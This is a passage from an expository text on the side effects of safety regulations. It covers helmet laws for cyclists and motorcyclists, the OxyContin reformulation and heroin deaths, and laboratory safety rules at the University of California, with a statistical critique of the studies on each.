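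Driving could also have affected the two age groups differently, because states were changing their rules for new drivers in the same period. Carpenter and Stehr found little connection between those rules and cycling, though they had no consistent data on which students drove. They also found no fall in cycling in the two years before a law, and no consistent effect in placebo tests on smoking, drinking or seat-belt use. The result is somewhat fragile, however, because without California the triple-difference estimate is still 3.0 points but no longer statistically significant.

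Counting the children who cycled at all in a year is a crude measure, since a child who goes from forty rides to one still counts as a cyclist. From 1991 to 1997 the student survey also recorded the number of rides. In those years the laws reduced rides by 11 percent among students aged 15 and under, though this estimate comes from fewer changes in the law and is less precise.

### The denominator problem

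The fall in cycling makes the fall in deaths harder to interpret. The number of injuries is the number of rides multiplied by the risk of injury on each ride, and a helmet law can change both. Suppose children in a state take a million rides a year and suffer 100 injuries. After a helmet law, they take 950,000 rides and suffer 85 injuries. Injuries have fallen by 15 percent, but injuries per 100,000 rides have fallen by only about 10.5 percent, from 10.0 to 8.9. Five of the 15 avoided injuries are due to children riding less. If rides had also fallen by 15 percent, the risk per ride would not have changed.

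The denominator problem arises when nobody has counted the rides. A researcher who divides injuries by the number of children instead will mistake less cycling for safer cycling. Even with a count of rides, the researcher has to assume that the rides children stopped taking were as dangerous as the ones they still take. If the most cautious children stopped first, the remaining rides would be riskier on average, and helmets would look less protective than they are.

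Carpenter and Stehr checked how many deaths the extra helmets alone could have prevented, using a formula first developed for seat belts:

F = E × Δh / (1 − E × h)

Here F is the proportional fall in deaths, E is the share of deaths that a helmet prevents, h is the share of riders who wear one, and Δh is the increase in that share. They had no direct estimate of E for bicycles, so they used the 34 percent estimate for motorcycle helmets. With h at 66 percent and Δh at 10 percentage points, deaths should fall by 4.4 percent. If rides also fell by 11 percent, deaths would fall by about 15 percent in total, not far from the 19 percent they observed.

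On these numbers, most of the fall in deaths came from children riding less, but this result depends heavily on E. Medical research credits bicycle helmets with preventing more than 80 percent of serious head injuries. Putting 80 percent into the formula gives a fall of 17 percent from helmets alone, which leaves little for reduced cycling to explain. But 80 percent is probably too high for deaths, since some cyclists die of other injuries. The true value of E lies somewhere between the two, and data on deaths can't show where.

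### Injuries on other wheels

Injuries to other parts of the body are another way to estimate how much children ride, because helmets do not protect knees or wrists. Chatterji and Markowitz (2013), in *Effects of Bicycle Helmet Laws on Children's Injuries*, used emergency-room records from 141 hospitals between 1991 and 2008. They compared age groups that helmet laws covered with those they did not, in states with and without laws. They also looked at injuries from skateboards, scooters and skates, which children might use instead of bicycles.

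| Injuries at ages 5 to 19 | Average count | Estimated effect of a law | Implied change in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, head | 1.06 | −13.7% | −0.15 |
| Bicycle, rest of body | 5.66 | −8.8% | −0.50 |
| Other wheeled sports, head | 0.28 | +25.5% | +0.07 |
| Other wheeled sports, rest of body | 3.29 | +10.0% | +0.33 |

The counts are averages per hospital, per year and per year of age, and the last column multiplies them by the estimated effects. If injuries to the rest of the body change in proportion to the amount of cycling, head injuries per ride fell by only about 5 percent. The increase in injuries from other wheeled sports offsets about half of the reduction in cyclists' head injuries and about 60 percent of the reduction in all cycling injuries. Chatterji and Markowitz also estimated the combined effect directly and found a 6 percent fall in head injuries and a 2 percent fall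 in all injuries, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish less riding from more careful riding, since a child who starts avoiding busy streets will also have fewer knee injuries. Survey evidence of less cycling makes the first explanation more likely, as does the rise in skateboard and scooter injuries, which more careful cycling would not cause.

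The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute, which promotes helmets, objected in *National Bureau of Economic Research paper is misleading* that Chatterji and Markowitz had not shown that the laws caused any of these changes. The comparison by age partly answers this objection, as does a test in which the next year's law had almost no effect on this year's head injuries. But the comparison would not rule out, say, a scooter craze among younger children that was strongest in the coastal states, where most of the laws were. The claim that children moved to other sports is therefore less certain than the claim that they cycled less.

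A decline in cycling need not make people unhealthy. Carpenter and Stehr found no reduction in students' overall exercise. Carpenter and Warman (2018), in *Do 'All-Age' Bicycle Helmet Laws Work?*, found that Canadian laws covering adults modestly reduced cycling and increased exercise at home in winter, with no meaningful effect on weight. People who cycle less still lose the pleasure or convenience of the rides, which none of these datasets record.

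### Thieves without helmets

People who steal a motorcycle on impulse, to show off or to get home after the last bus, seldom have a helmet with them. Where helmets are compulsory, the police can easily spot a rider without one and have a reason to stop him. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, tested whether helmet laws reduced theft in West Germany, where the police kept detailed records of stolen vehicles.

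West Germany required helmets on faster motorcycles from January 1976 and on less powerful ones from July 1978. Riders who ignored the rule faced no penalty, and thefts per 1,000 registered motorcycles did not fall. In August 1980 the government introduced on-the-spot fines. Thefts then declined, and by 1986 the rate was less than 40 percent of its 1980 level, which meant about 100,000 fewer thefts a year.

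The thieves could have turned to other vehicles, which criminologists call displacement. Car thefts rose by only 6,000 between 1980 and 1986, about as much as in the seven years before the fines. Bicycle thefts rose at first, but by 1986 they were more than 50,000 below their 1980 level. The bicycle figures are less reliable, because household insurance stopped covering bicycles around 1983 and owners may have reported fewer thefts. Mayhew and colleagues suggest that a car or a bicycle is a poor substitute for someone who wants an easy, exciting ride. A professional thief planning to sell a motorcycle can bring a helmet, so the size of the fall in motorcycle thefts suggests that most had been impulsive.

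The study's main weakness is that it lacks a proper comparison group. Mayhew and colleagues point out that all other kinds of theft together rose by 21 percent between 1980 and 1986, which makes a general decline in crime an unlikely explanation. Germany's slowest mopeds would have been a better comparison, because their riders did not need helmets until October 1985 and thefts of them should not have fallen before then, but the study does not separate them from other motorcycles.

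Motorcycle thefts also fell after helmet laws elsewhere, which makes coincidence a less plausible explanation for the German fall. In London, they fell by 24 percent, from 5,280 to 3,997, in the year after a helmet law took effect in June 1973. In Dutch crime surveys, the share of people reporting a motorcycle theft fell from 10.0 percent in 1974 to 6.4 percent in 1975, the year of the Dutch law. *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India* (Natarajan and Clarke, 1994) reports the same effect in that city. These are all simple before-and-after comparisons, but the laws took effect in different years, so a different local cause each time is unlikely.

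### Organ donors after repeals

The fall in theft was a beneficial side effect, but helmet laws also have a harmful one. By saving riders' lives, they reduce the number of possible organ donors. Almost all deceased donors are brain dead but on a ventilator, so oxygenated blood still reaches their organs. A rider without a helmet can become such a donor because a crash can cause a fatal head injury but leave the rest of the body unharmed.

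Dickert-Conlin, Elder and Moore (2010), in *Donorcycles*, used changes in state helmet laws to measure how much the laws reduce the supply of organ donors. After the federal government stopped pressing states to require helmets in 1995, six states repealed laws that had covered all riders, and one of them, Louisiana, restored its law in 2004. Dickert-Conlin and colleagues compared donor numbers in these states with those in other states between 1994 and 2007, and found that a law covering all riders reduced the number of donors who died in motor accidents by about 0.5 per million residents, or 10 percent. About a fifth of deceased donors in 2007 had died in motor accidents, so the reduction is roughly 2 percent of all deceased donors.

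Men account for about 90 percent of motorcyclists' deaths, so the effect should appear mainly among men, and it did. The laws reduced the number of male donors who died in motor accidents by 16 percent, and by 31 percent among men aged 18 to 34, while the estimate for women was almost zero. The laws had no significant effect on the number of donors who died from other causes, such as homicide or suicide.

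The evidence comes from only seven changes in the law. The donor records group motorcyclists with people who died in cars, so the link to motorcycles is indirect. When Dickert-Conlin and colleagues subtracted the change in donors who died in other kinds of accident, the estimate remained significant for men but not for both sexes together. In a later student thesis, *The Impact of Universal Motorcycle Helmet Regulation on Deceased Organ Donors* (2019), Jaehnert judged this approach flawed and found that the laws' effect on riders' deaths did not hold in more recent years.

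Repeals also led more people to ride. In the four years after a repeal, motorcycle registrations per resident rose by 42 percent, compared with 15 percent in other states. Some of the additional deaths, and therefore some of the additional donors, came from this increase in riding. Holding registrations constant reduced the estimated effect on deaths by only about a ninth, but registrations are an imperfect measure of how much people ride.

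By this estimate, every 100 additional rider deaths after a repeal produced about 12 organ donors, whose organs prevented or delayed as many as 33 deaths among patients waiting for a transplant. The loss of these organs is a real harm of helmet laws, but it is much smaller than the benefit of the rider deaths the laws prevent.

A larger supply of organs can help patients even as the waiting list gets longer, so the length of the list is a poor measure of the benefit. Dickert-Conlin, Elder and Teltser, in *Allocating Scarce Organs*, used the same kind of law changes and found that each additional organ from a deceased donor led five more people in the region to join the list. Marginal Revolution's *Donor Cycle Dynamics* (2019) explains that many patients who could benefit from a transplant never join because their chances are so low.

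### Do protected riders take more risks?

Peltzman argued that people drive more dangerously in safer cars, and riders might likewise become reckless once they have helmets. His 1975 study examined the federal car standards of the 1960s, which required seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. According to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, a sympathetic account, he found that deaths among people in cars fell but deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists rose, leaving the total unchanged. He tentatively suggested that drivers drove more "intensely" because they were less likely to die in a crash. Economists now call this the Peltzman effect, or risk compensation.

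Risk compensation increases injuries, while doing less of an activity reduces them. Suppose helmets alone would reduce 100 injuries to 80. If riders also become careless and crash 10 percent more often per ride, there will be 88 injuries. If they ride as carefully as before but 10 percent less often, there will be 72. If they become careless and also ride less, there will be about 79, and a researcher who sees only that total could conclude that behaviour had not changed.

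Complete offsetting, as in Peltzman's result, seems to be unusual. The Fraser Institute's account cites a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, in which compulsory head-and-neck restraints led to more accidents per race but almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, so the change in driving offset only part of the added safety.

There is little sign that motorcyclists offset even part of the benefit of American helmet laws by taking more risks. In states that require all riders to wear helmets, about 98 percent do, compared with 54 percent elsewhere. If a helmet prevents 34 percent of deaths, the seat-belt formula predicts that such a law would reduce deaths by about 18 percent. The studies that Dickert-Conlin and colleagues review found reductions of more than 20 percent compared with laws that cover only young riders, and of 27 to 29 percent compared with no law.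 Risk compensation would make the reduction smaller than the formula predicts, while less riding would make it larger. Dickert-Conlin and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced motorcycle registrations by 14 percent.

A more direct test comes from Uruguay, where motorcycle helmets became compulsory in 2007 but the department of Soriano refused to enforce the rule until November 2013. Carozzi, Cid and colleagues (2021), in *Mandatory Helmet Use and the Severity of Motorcycle Accidents*, compared Soriano with the rest of the country before and after enforcement began there. Among people in motorcycle accidents in Soriano, helmet use rose by about 90 percentage points, and the share who died or were seriously injured fell by about 5 percentage points, from 11 percent. Neither the number of accidents nor their type changed significantly.

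Carozzi and colleagues take this as evidence against risk compensation, and it is evidence against a large effect. But the estimate for the number of accidents is imprecise, with a 95 percent range of plus or minus about 1.2 people per town per month, compared with an average of about four people a month in motorcycle accidents in a Uruguayan town. The police records also contain no count of trips, so a fall in riding could hide a moderate increase in risk-taking.

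## Abuse-resistant OxyContin and heroin deaths

American states adopted car-seat and helmet laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not. They could not do this with OxyContin, because a version of the painkiller that was harder to misuse reached every state in the same week of August 2010. Heroin deaths began to climb a month later. To find out whether the new pills were the cause, economists compared states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had.

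### The new pill

OxyContin releases a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine, over 12 hours. People who misused the original pill often crushed it and snorted or injected the powder, which delivered the whole dose at once and made a fatal overdose more likely. In April 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a version that turned gummy when crushed. The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original on 5 August and began shipping only the new version four days later. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) reports that Purdue gave no public notice, so users had little chance to stock up.

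No law required Purdue to develop the new pill and withdraw the old one, and the FDA only approved the change. It was still a safety measure, because it was meant to reduce a particular harm and people who took the drug could not opt out. The FDA has since encouraged other manufacturers to make opioids that are harder to misuse.

The change worked if judged only by misuse of OxyContin. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reports that this misuse fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014 in a national household survey. People could still misuse the new pill by swallowing too many.

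### Comparing states by exposure

Evans and colleagues first worked out when the markets for oxycodone and heroin had changed. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, then picked the month at which the two curves differed most clearly. That month was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. Shipments of seven other opioids showed no significant downturn in the third quarter of 2010, so doctors had probably not become warier of opioids in general.

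The timing fits the new pill, but it would fit any other national event of late summer 2010 equally well. Alpert and colleagues therefore used differences in exposure. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where the most people had misused the old one. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who said they had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. The regression is

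Yₛₜ = αₛ + γₜ + δₜ × Misuseₛ + εₛₜ

Here Yₛₜ is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, αₛ is a baseline for each state, and γₜ is a baseline for each year. Misuseₛ is the state's percentage from the years before the change, so later events cannot affect it. The coefficient δₜ is the extra rise in heroin deaths between 2009 and year t for each additional percentage point of earlier misuse.

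Suppose that 0.4 percent of people in one state and 0.9 percent in another misused the old pill, and that both states had 1.0 heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2009. By 2012 the rate is 1.8 in the low-misuse state and 2.6 in the high-misuse state, so it has risen by 0.8 and 1.6. Then

δ = (1.6 − 0.8) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.6

Each point of earlier misuse goes with 1.6 more heroin deaths per 100,000. The actual estimate for 2012 was 1.66.

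This is difference-in-differences with a continuous measure of misuse in place of two groups. It assumes a version of parallel trends, which is that without the new pill, heroin deaths would have risen equally in both states. Data from the years before 2010 support this assumption. States with above-median misuse averaged 0.84 heroin deaths per 100,000 people and the others 0.79, and Alpert and colleagues found no sign that the two rates were diverging.

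The main estimates cover 2008 to 2013 and allow for any earlier difference in trend. With controls for population, unemployment and state drug policies, each extra point of earlier misuse led to 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013 (95 percent range about 0.4 to 4.6), compared with an average of only 1.1 before the change. However, a full point is more than the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island. A difference of one standard deviation between states, 0.23 points, implies about 0.6 more deaths per 100,000.

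The effect was specific to OxyContin. When Alpert and colleagues added earlier misuse of all painkillers to the regression, the OxyContin estimate rose to 3.6, while general misuse predicted slightly fewer heroin deaths. This makes it harder to attribute the rise in heroin deaths to a policy aimed at opioids in general.

Survey error may also explain some of the fall in misuse in the worst states, because a state with an unusually high figure in one survey will tend to have a lower one in the next. For each point of earlier misuse, misuse fell by 0.8 points between 2008–2009 and 2012–2013, but by only 0.4 points when measured from 2004–2005. This error is less of a concern for the heroin result, which was 2.7 when Alpert and colleagues ranked states by the 2004–2005 survey alone, though it fell to 1.3 with the 2008–2009 survey alone.

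### From state differences to a national total

The year baselines also remove any effect of the new pill that was the same in every state, so an exposure design can estimate only how the effect differed between states. Estimating the total national effect requires another assumption.

Alpert and colleagues assumed that the effect was proportional to earlier misuse all the way down to zero. In the two-state example, the new pill would then have caused 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 of the low-misuse state's 0.8 additional deaths, or 80 percent. A state with no misuse would have had only the remaining rise of 0.16. The same calculation with the real data implies that heroin deaths, which doubled between 2010 and 2013, would have risen by only 21 percent without the new pill. Alpert and colleagues concluded that the pill caused as much as 80 percent of the increase.

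No state had zero misuse, so the 80 percent figure depends on extending a line beyond the data. It is too high if heroin dealers expanded only where they expected many customers, because the effect in low-misuse states would then have been small. If dealers who expanded in high-misuse states also sold heroin across the state line, the figure is too low. The difference between states is much better established than the national share.

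### Other reasons heroin deaths might have risen

Many states were setting up databases that let doctors see which opioids a patient had already been prescribed, but these probably did not cause the rise in heroin deaths. Patients who could no longer collect pills from several doctors might have turned to heroin, yet controlling for the databases hardly changed Alpert and colleagues' estimate. Evans and colleagues also found that heroin deaths followed almost the same path in states that started a database before 2010 and states that started one later. Besides, states had introduced the databases gradually, a few each year since 2004, which would not produce a sudden national rise.

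The closure of Florida's "pill mills" is a more serious rival explanation. These clinics prescribed opioids and supplied them in the same visit. Florida received 25 percent of the country's oxycodone shipments in 2009, and many of the clinics' customers came from other states. The authorities closed many clinics in 2010 and 2011, which could also have pushed people towards heroin. When Alpert and colleagues left out Florida, their estimate was 2.7, and when they also left out Kentucky and West Virginia, it was 2.2. It was 2.7 in the western states alone, where few people used Florida's clinics, though this estimate is much less precise.

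Evans and colleagues point out that the most important measures against the clinics took effect in the second half of 2011, after heroin deaths had begun to rise. But they found signs that the closures contributed to the rise. They used Florida hospital records to identify the states whose residents had probably visited the clinics. In those states, the most likely turning point for heroin deaths was October 2011, when Florida's reforms were fully in force, while in the other states it was August 2010. By the end of 2014, heroin deaths had risen by a factor of 4.5 in the first group and 3.5 in the second. Evans and colleagues concluded that the closures explain at most a quarter of the increase in the first group.

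Heroin was also getting cheaper. In 2012 dollars, a pure gram cost more than $3,000 in 1981 and less than $500 in 2012. But most of that decline came before 2010, and Alpert and colleagues found that prices did not fall faster in states with more OxyContin misuse. Price data would not show that heroin was also becoming easier to get. Mexican suppliers had been moving into suburbs and rural areas, where they took orders by phone and delivered. If they favoured places with many opioid users, heroin deaths would have risen faster there even without the new pill. This would explain a gradual rise better than an abrupt one, though easy delivery may be part of the reason so many people switched when the pill changed.

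Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, came too late to start the rise in heroin deaths. It became common in the heroin supply from 2013, so Evans and colleagues ended their main analysis in 2012. In a 2016 review that Alpert and colleagues discuss, Compton, Jones and Baldwin objected that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Heroin deaths had edged up from 2007, but that does not explain why they accelerated sharply in 2010, or why they accelerated most in the states with the most OxyContin misuse.

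### Did the new pill save lives overall?

A safety measure can increase deaths even if most people respond as intended, provided the substitute is dangerous enough. Evans and colleagues put the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at about 0.15 percent for people who use painkillers recreationally and 0.5 percent for people who use heroin. At those rates, total deaths rise if more than 30 percent of the people who give up painkillers take up heroin.

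Both teams cite a survey of people in treatment for drug misuse. Only 3 percent of the OxyContin users surveyed said they had stopped misusing drugs altogether after the change. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of those had chosen heroin. That is far above the 30 percent threshold, but people in treatment are usually heavy users, and casual users presumably found it easier to stop. The threshold would also be higher for people who injected OxyContin, since they probably faced above-average risk to begin with.

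Alpert and colleagues estimated the effect on several kinds of overdose death:

| Deaths per 100,000 involving | Average, 2008–2009 | Effect by 2013 per point of earlier misuse | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 1.1 | +2.5 | +0.4 to +4.6 |
| Natural and semi-synthetic opioids, including oxycodone | 3.2 | −2.4 | −5.7 to +0.9 |
| Synthetic opioids such as fentanyl | 0.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 to +1.3 |
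| All opioids except heroin | 5.2 | −0.4 | −3.7 to +2.9 |
| Any drug | 13.1 | +1.3 | −4.2 to +6.9 |

Deaths from drugs like oxycodone seem to have fallen, but the drop was not statistically significant in this version of the regression. Alpert and colleagues concluded that switching to other drugs "completely unraveled the benefits" of the new pill. The range in the last row includes both a substantial fall in total deaths and a larger rise, so it does not support such a definite conclusion.

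Evans and colleagues similarly claimed in their abstract that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented. But they found only that national deaths from heroin and other opioids combined showed no statistically significant break in trend. This is consistent with one-for-one replacement, but also with a modest net rise or fall in deaths.

Their comparison between states is more informative. They divided states into four groups according to whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths had been above or below the median in 2008 and 2009, using heroin deaths as a sign of how easy heroin was to buy. The table shows how much faster or slower the monthly death rate grew after August 2010 than before, in deaths per 10 million people per month.

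| Before the change | Heroin deaths, to 2012 | Heroin and other opioids, to 2012 | Heroin and other opioids, to 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little oxycodone, little heroin | +0.08 | −0.45 | +0.03 |
| Much oxycodone, little heroin | +0.24 | −0.75 | −0.36 |
| Little oxycodone, much heroin | +0.10 | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| Much oxycodone, much heroin | +0.49 | +0.10 | +0.48 |

Heroin deaths accelerated most where both drugs had been common. Growth of 0.49 a month would double the earlier heroin death rate in about a year and a half.

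The figures for all opioids look much worse when the data run to 2014 because the estimates of growth before August 2010 changed, not because the new pill became more harmful with time. In the states with little of either drug, estimated growth before August 2010 fell from 0.74 to 0.25, although the deaths in those years were the same. Estimated growth after that date was almost identical in both versions (0.29 and 0.28). The regression adjusts for age, race and unemployment, and the extra years presumably altered those adjustments. The before-and-after change within any one group of states is therefore fragile.

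The differences between groups of states are more consistent. Whichever end date Evans and colleagues used, growth in total opioid deaths changed by about 0.5 more in states with a lot of both drugs than in states with little of either. In states with a lot of oxycodone but little heroin, it changed by 0.3 to 0.4 less than in states with little of either, though that difference could be due to chance. The new pill may therefore have reduced deaths where heroin was hard to find and increased them where it was easy to find.

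### Why the answer can change with time

The two studies cover only the first few years, and the new pill's harm probably came sooner than its main benefit. People who already misused OxyContin could switch to heroin within weeks. The benefit would come more slowly, from people who never started misusing OxyContin because the new pill was less attractive.

An invented example shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose 20,000 people switch to heroin and stay on it. Using the death rates above, that adds 20,000 × (0.5 − 0.15) percent = 70 deaths a year. Suppose also that the new pill stops 10,000 people a year from starting to misuse painkillers, and that each year's group would have had 15 deaths annually. In the first year, the change causes a net increase of 70 − 15 = 55 deaths. By the fifth year, it causes a net decrease of 75 − 70 = 5, and the decrease grows each year. If fentanyl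 then doubles the risk of using heroin, the switch adds 170 deaths a year, and the sixth year has a net increase of 80. Studies ending after three, five and six years could therefore have three different results, all of them correct.

Evans and colleagues expected only a small long-run benefit, perhaps 120 fewer opioid and heroin deaths a year nationally. They added that the benefit could take a decade or more to appear, because heroin users who die of an overdose do so on average 5 to 10 years after starting.

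Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison between states to 2017. They found that states with more OxyContin misuse before the reformulation later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and cocaine, and in overdose deaths overall. They attribute this to the new pill sending many customers to illegal dealers, whose markets then grew and moved on to new products. A bigger illegal market can also harm people who never used OxyContin.

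The cocaine result poses a problem for the earlier work, in which Alpert and colleagues used cocaine deaths as a placebo test and found little effect up to 2013. The test was probably sound at the time. By 2017, more than 70 percent of cocaine deaths also involved a synthetic opioid, so the new pill could plausibly affect cocaine deaths, and they no longer worked as a placebo.

Overdose deaths are also only part of the harm. People who inject heroin can catch hepatitis C from shared needles. Powell and Pacula cite 2019 research, including their own with Alpert, that links the switch to heroin with a rise in infectious diseases. They point out that this would be a harm of the new pill even if total overdoses had stayed the same.

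A longer study period also gives other causes more time to make states' death rates diverge. Between 2009 and 2017, overdose deaths rose by 27 per 100,000 in the ten worst-affected states and by less than one in the ten least affected, according to NBER's *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation*, a summary of Powell and Pacula's work. Fentanyl reached some states before others, and if it happened to reach states with high OxyContin misuse first, the regression would attribute some deaths caused by its arrival to the new pill. Regional differences in fentanyl's arrival are unlikely to explain the whole result, because Powell and Pacula found that states with high misuse tended to have neighbours with low misuse. But their evidence that the new pill increased total overdose deaths by 2017 is weaker than their evidence that it increased heroin deaths in the first three years.

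## Laboratory safety rules and research output at the University of California

In a 2013 survey by the journal *Nature* and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), one in five respondents said that safety rules had hurt their productivity. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) tests this belief by studying the University of California, which sharply tightened its rules after a death at UCLA. The paper finds no significant fall in the number of papers published, but this doesn't show that the rules had no downsides.

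### The accident and the new rules

On 29 December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant in an organic chemistry lab at UCLA, was transferring a highly flammable liquid when the plunger came out of her syringe. She was not wearing a lab coat, and her sweater caught fire. She died 18 days later. In December 2011 prosecutors charged the university's governing board and Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the lab. It was the first criminal case against a professor over laboratory safety. The university settled in July 2012 and agreed to adopt new safety practices on all its campuses.

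UCLA had started much earlier. Gibson, Schröder and Wayne (2014), in *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident*, report that attendance at safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012, counting a person once for each class. Inspections rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 4,500 in 2012. Labs had to write procedures for their hazardous chemicals, and from 2010 some inspectors arrived unannounced. Those inspectors found about 7 lab-coat violations per 100 lab groups in 2010 and about 1 per 100 in 2011.

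So researchers' behaviour did change, although Gibson and his co-authors all worked for the university whose programme they were judging. They had not yet established whether accidents became less frequent, so the benefit to weigh against any lost research is unknown.

Professors also had a new reason to fear prosecution. Because this fear began at the same time as the rules, Galasso and colleagues could estimate only the combined effect of the two.

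### Theoretical chemists as the comparison group

The accident happened during a recession, when the university was imposing unpaid leave and restricting hiring, and those cuts could also have reduced research. Galasso and colleagues therefore compared "wet labs", which experiment with chemicals and biological material, with "dry labs", which use theory and computer models. Both kinds of lab belonged to the same university and went through the same recession, but the new rules hardly affected the dry labs.

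To find the labs, Galasso and colleagues searched 105 leading journals for articles published since 1998 and usually took the last author to be the head of the lab, since chemistry papers customarily list the head last. They kept labs that had been active for at least three years and published at or above the median rate, and left out Harran's. Chemistry doctoral students then read each lab's website and its head's CV and publications, and classified the lab as wet if it was equipped to handle chemicals, biological specimens or similar materials. The resulting sample had 512 wet labs and 80 dry ones, which published 50,341 journal articles between 2004 and 2017.

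Before the accident, wet labs averaged 6.2 articles a year and dry labs 6.3, with no sign that their trends were diverging. Later events could still have biased the comparison. Funding for computer science grew faster than funding for chemistry after 2009, which may have helped dry labs and made the rules look more harmful than they were. But some theorists in dry labs write papers with experimenters. If experiments slowed down, those labs would have published less too, and the comparison would understate the loss.

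### What happened to the number of papers

The regression has a baseline for each lab and each year. It also controls for how long the lab's head had been at the university and how many articles the lab had published in the previous three years.

| Outcome, per lab per year | Labs | Estimated effect | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | All campuses | −0.28 | −1.24 to +0.68 |
| Articles in the top tenth by citations | All campuses | 0.00 | −0.24 to +0.24 |
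| All articles, heads who stayed throughout | All campuses | −0.38 | −1.60 to +0.83 |
| All articles | UCLA only | 0.00 | −2.06 to +2.05 |
| Articles per lab member | UCLA only | +0.20 | −0.59 to +0.98 |

Galasso and colleagues calculated that wet labs would have published about 8.9 articles a year after 2008 without the change. The main estimate is therefore a fall of about 3 percent, with a range from a 14 percent fall to an 8 percent rise. They had also found a fall of about 3 percent in a 2022 draft with 609 labs. When they classified labs by the labs' journals rather than by the students' reading, they found an increase of 0.13 articles, which was also indistinguishable from zero.

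The yearly estimates dip slightly between 2012 and 2015 and then recover. Galasso and colleagues suggest that the rules may have slowed research a little until labs developed routines and the safety office simplified its paperwork. That is plausible, but none of the yearly estimates differs significantly from zero, so the dip could be due to chance.

The estimate is probably too small because the regression treats every year from 2009 as "after". At the Davis campus, training and inspections didn't increase much until after the 2012 settlement. If most campuses were like Davis, a 10 percent loss that began in 2013 would average less than 6 percent over the nine years. Papers also take time to write and publish, so many published in 2009 must have reported experiments from before the accident.

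The other is the control for articles in the previous three years, which the rules also affect once they have been in force for a while. Suppose each extra article in the previous three years predicts 0.1 more articles this year. If the rules permanently reduce a lab's output by one article a year, its three-year total will eventually be three articles lower. The control will then account for 0.3 of this year's loss, so the estimated loss will be only 0.7. All the published versions of the regression include this control.

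### Reading an estimate near zero

Chemistry World's *Research productivity is not a hostage to good safety in the lab* reported that the study "debunks" the view that safety is a tax on research. Safety+Health's *Research labs can be both safe and productive, report shows* said that stricter safety measures don't reduce productivity. Galasso and colleagues were mostly more careful, and wrote that their results "do not support the claim" of a significant tax.

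The difference matters because a result that isn't statistically significant can mean either that the effect is small or that the study was too imprecise to detect it. The main estimate of −0.28 is midway between zero and −0.56, so the data fit a loss of 0.56 articles per lab, or about 6 percent, as well as they fit no loss. A loss of that size would be more than 200 articles a year across the university's wet labs.

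The UCLA results show why the range matters more than the estimate. The UCLA estimate is −0.002 articles, which Galasso and colleagues point out is even smaller than the main estimate of −0.28. But UCLA has only about a seventh of the labs, so the range extends about two articles in each direction, or more than a quarter of an average lab's output. This makes the UCLA estimate much weaker evidence of a small effect than the main one. The range for highly cited articles is also wide. It includes a loss of about a quarter of the 0.86 such articles that wet labs averaged each year before the accident.

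The main range rules out some large effects. Galasso and colleagues cite research in which scientists' output fell by about 20 percent after they unexpectedly lost a productive and helpful co-author, and by about 15 percent after they lost equipment. Both losses fall outside the range. Galasso and colleagues also cite a study in which productivity in coal mines fell by 11 percent when safety increased after disasters. That loss is inside the range, so the California study can't show that safety rules reduced chemists' output by less than the increase in safety reduced miners' productivity.

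An equivalence test makes this kind of reasoning exact. It starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter, whereas an ordinary test starts from the assumption that the effect is zero. The researcher can claim a small effect only if the data contradict the assumption that it is large enough to matter. The researcher therefore has to decide how large an effect would matter, preferably before anyone sees the results.

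Suppose the university had decided that a change of less than 10 percent in either direction was unimportant. Ten percent of 8.9 articles is 0.89. The standard error is 0.488, so the test for a loss is

(−0.28 − (−0.89)) / 0.488 = 1.25

The test statistic for a loss must exceed 1.645 to reject a loss of 10 percent or more at the usual 5 percent level, and it doesn't. The matching test for a gain gives (0.89 − (−0.28)) / 0.488 = 2.40, which passes. Both tests must pass, so the study hasn't shown that the effect is smaller than 10 percent in either direction. With a limit of 15 percent, or 1.33 articles, the test for a loss gives 2.15 and both tests pass.

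Checking whether the whole 90 percent range lies within the limits gives the same answer. The range runs from −1.08 to +0.52 articles, or from −12 to +6 percent. If the design is sound, the study is therefore good evidence against a loss of more than about 12 percent, but it does not rule out smaller losses. A sample-size calculation could show how many labs a test of a stricter limit would need.

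### The same number of papers, but different chemistry

A lab can publish as many papers as before and still give up some of its research. Galasso and colleagues looked for this at UCLA, using a database that lists the chemicals in each article and another that has their official hazard labels. On average, wet labs didn't reduce their work with dangerous chemicals relative to dry labs. (Dry labs are a usable comparison here because they write about dangerous chemicals too, in simulations.)

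The results differed for the labs that had worked with dangerous chemicals most. Galasso and colleagues took the 42 wet labs whose heads were at UCLA throughout, classified the top fifth (eight labs) as high-hazard, and compared them with the other 34.

| Outcome in high-hazard labs, relative to other wet labs | Estimated effect | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All articles in the chemicals database, per year | −0.31 | −1.84 to +1.23 |
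| Articles involving dangerous chemicals, per year | −1.17 | −2.14 to −0.21 |
| Articles involving flammable chemicals, per year | −0.97 | −1.90 to −0.03 |
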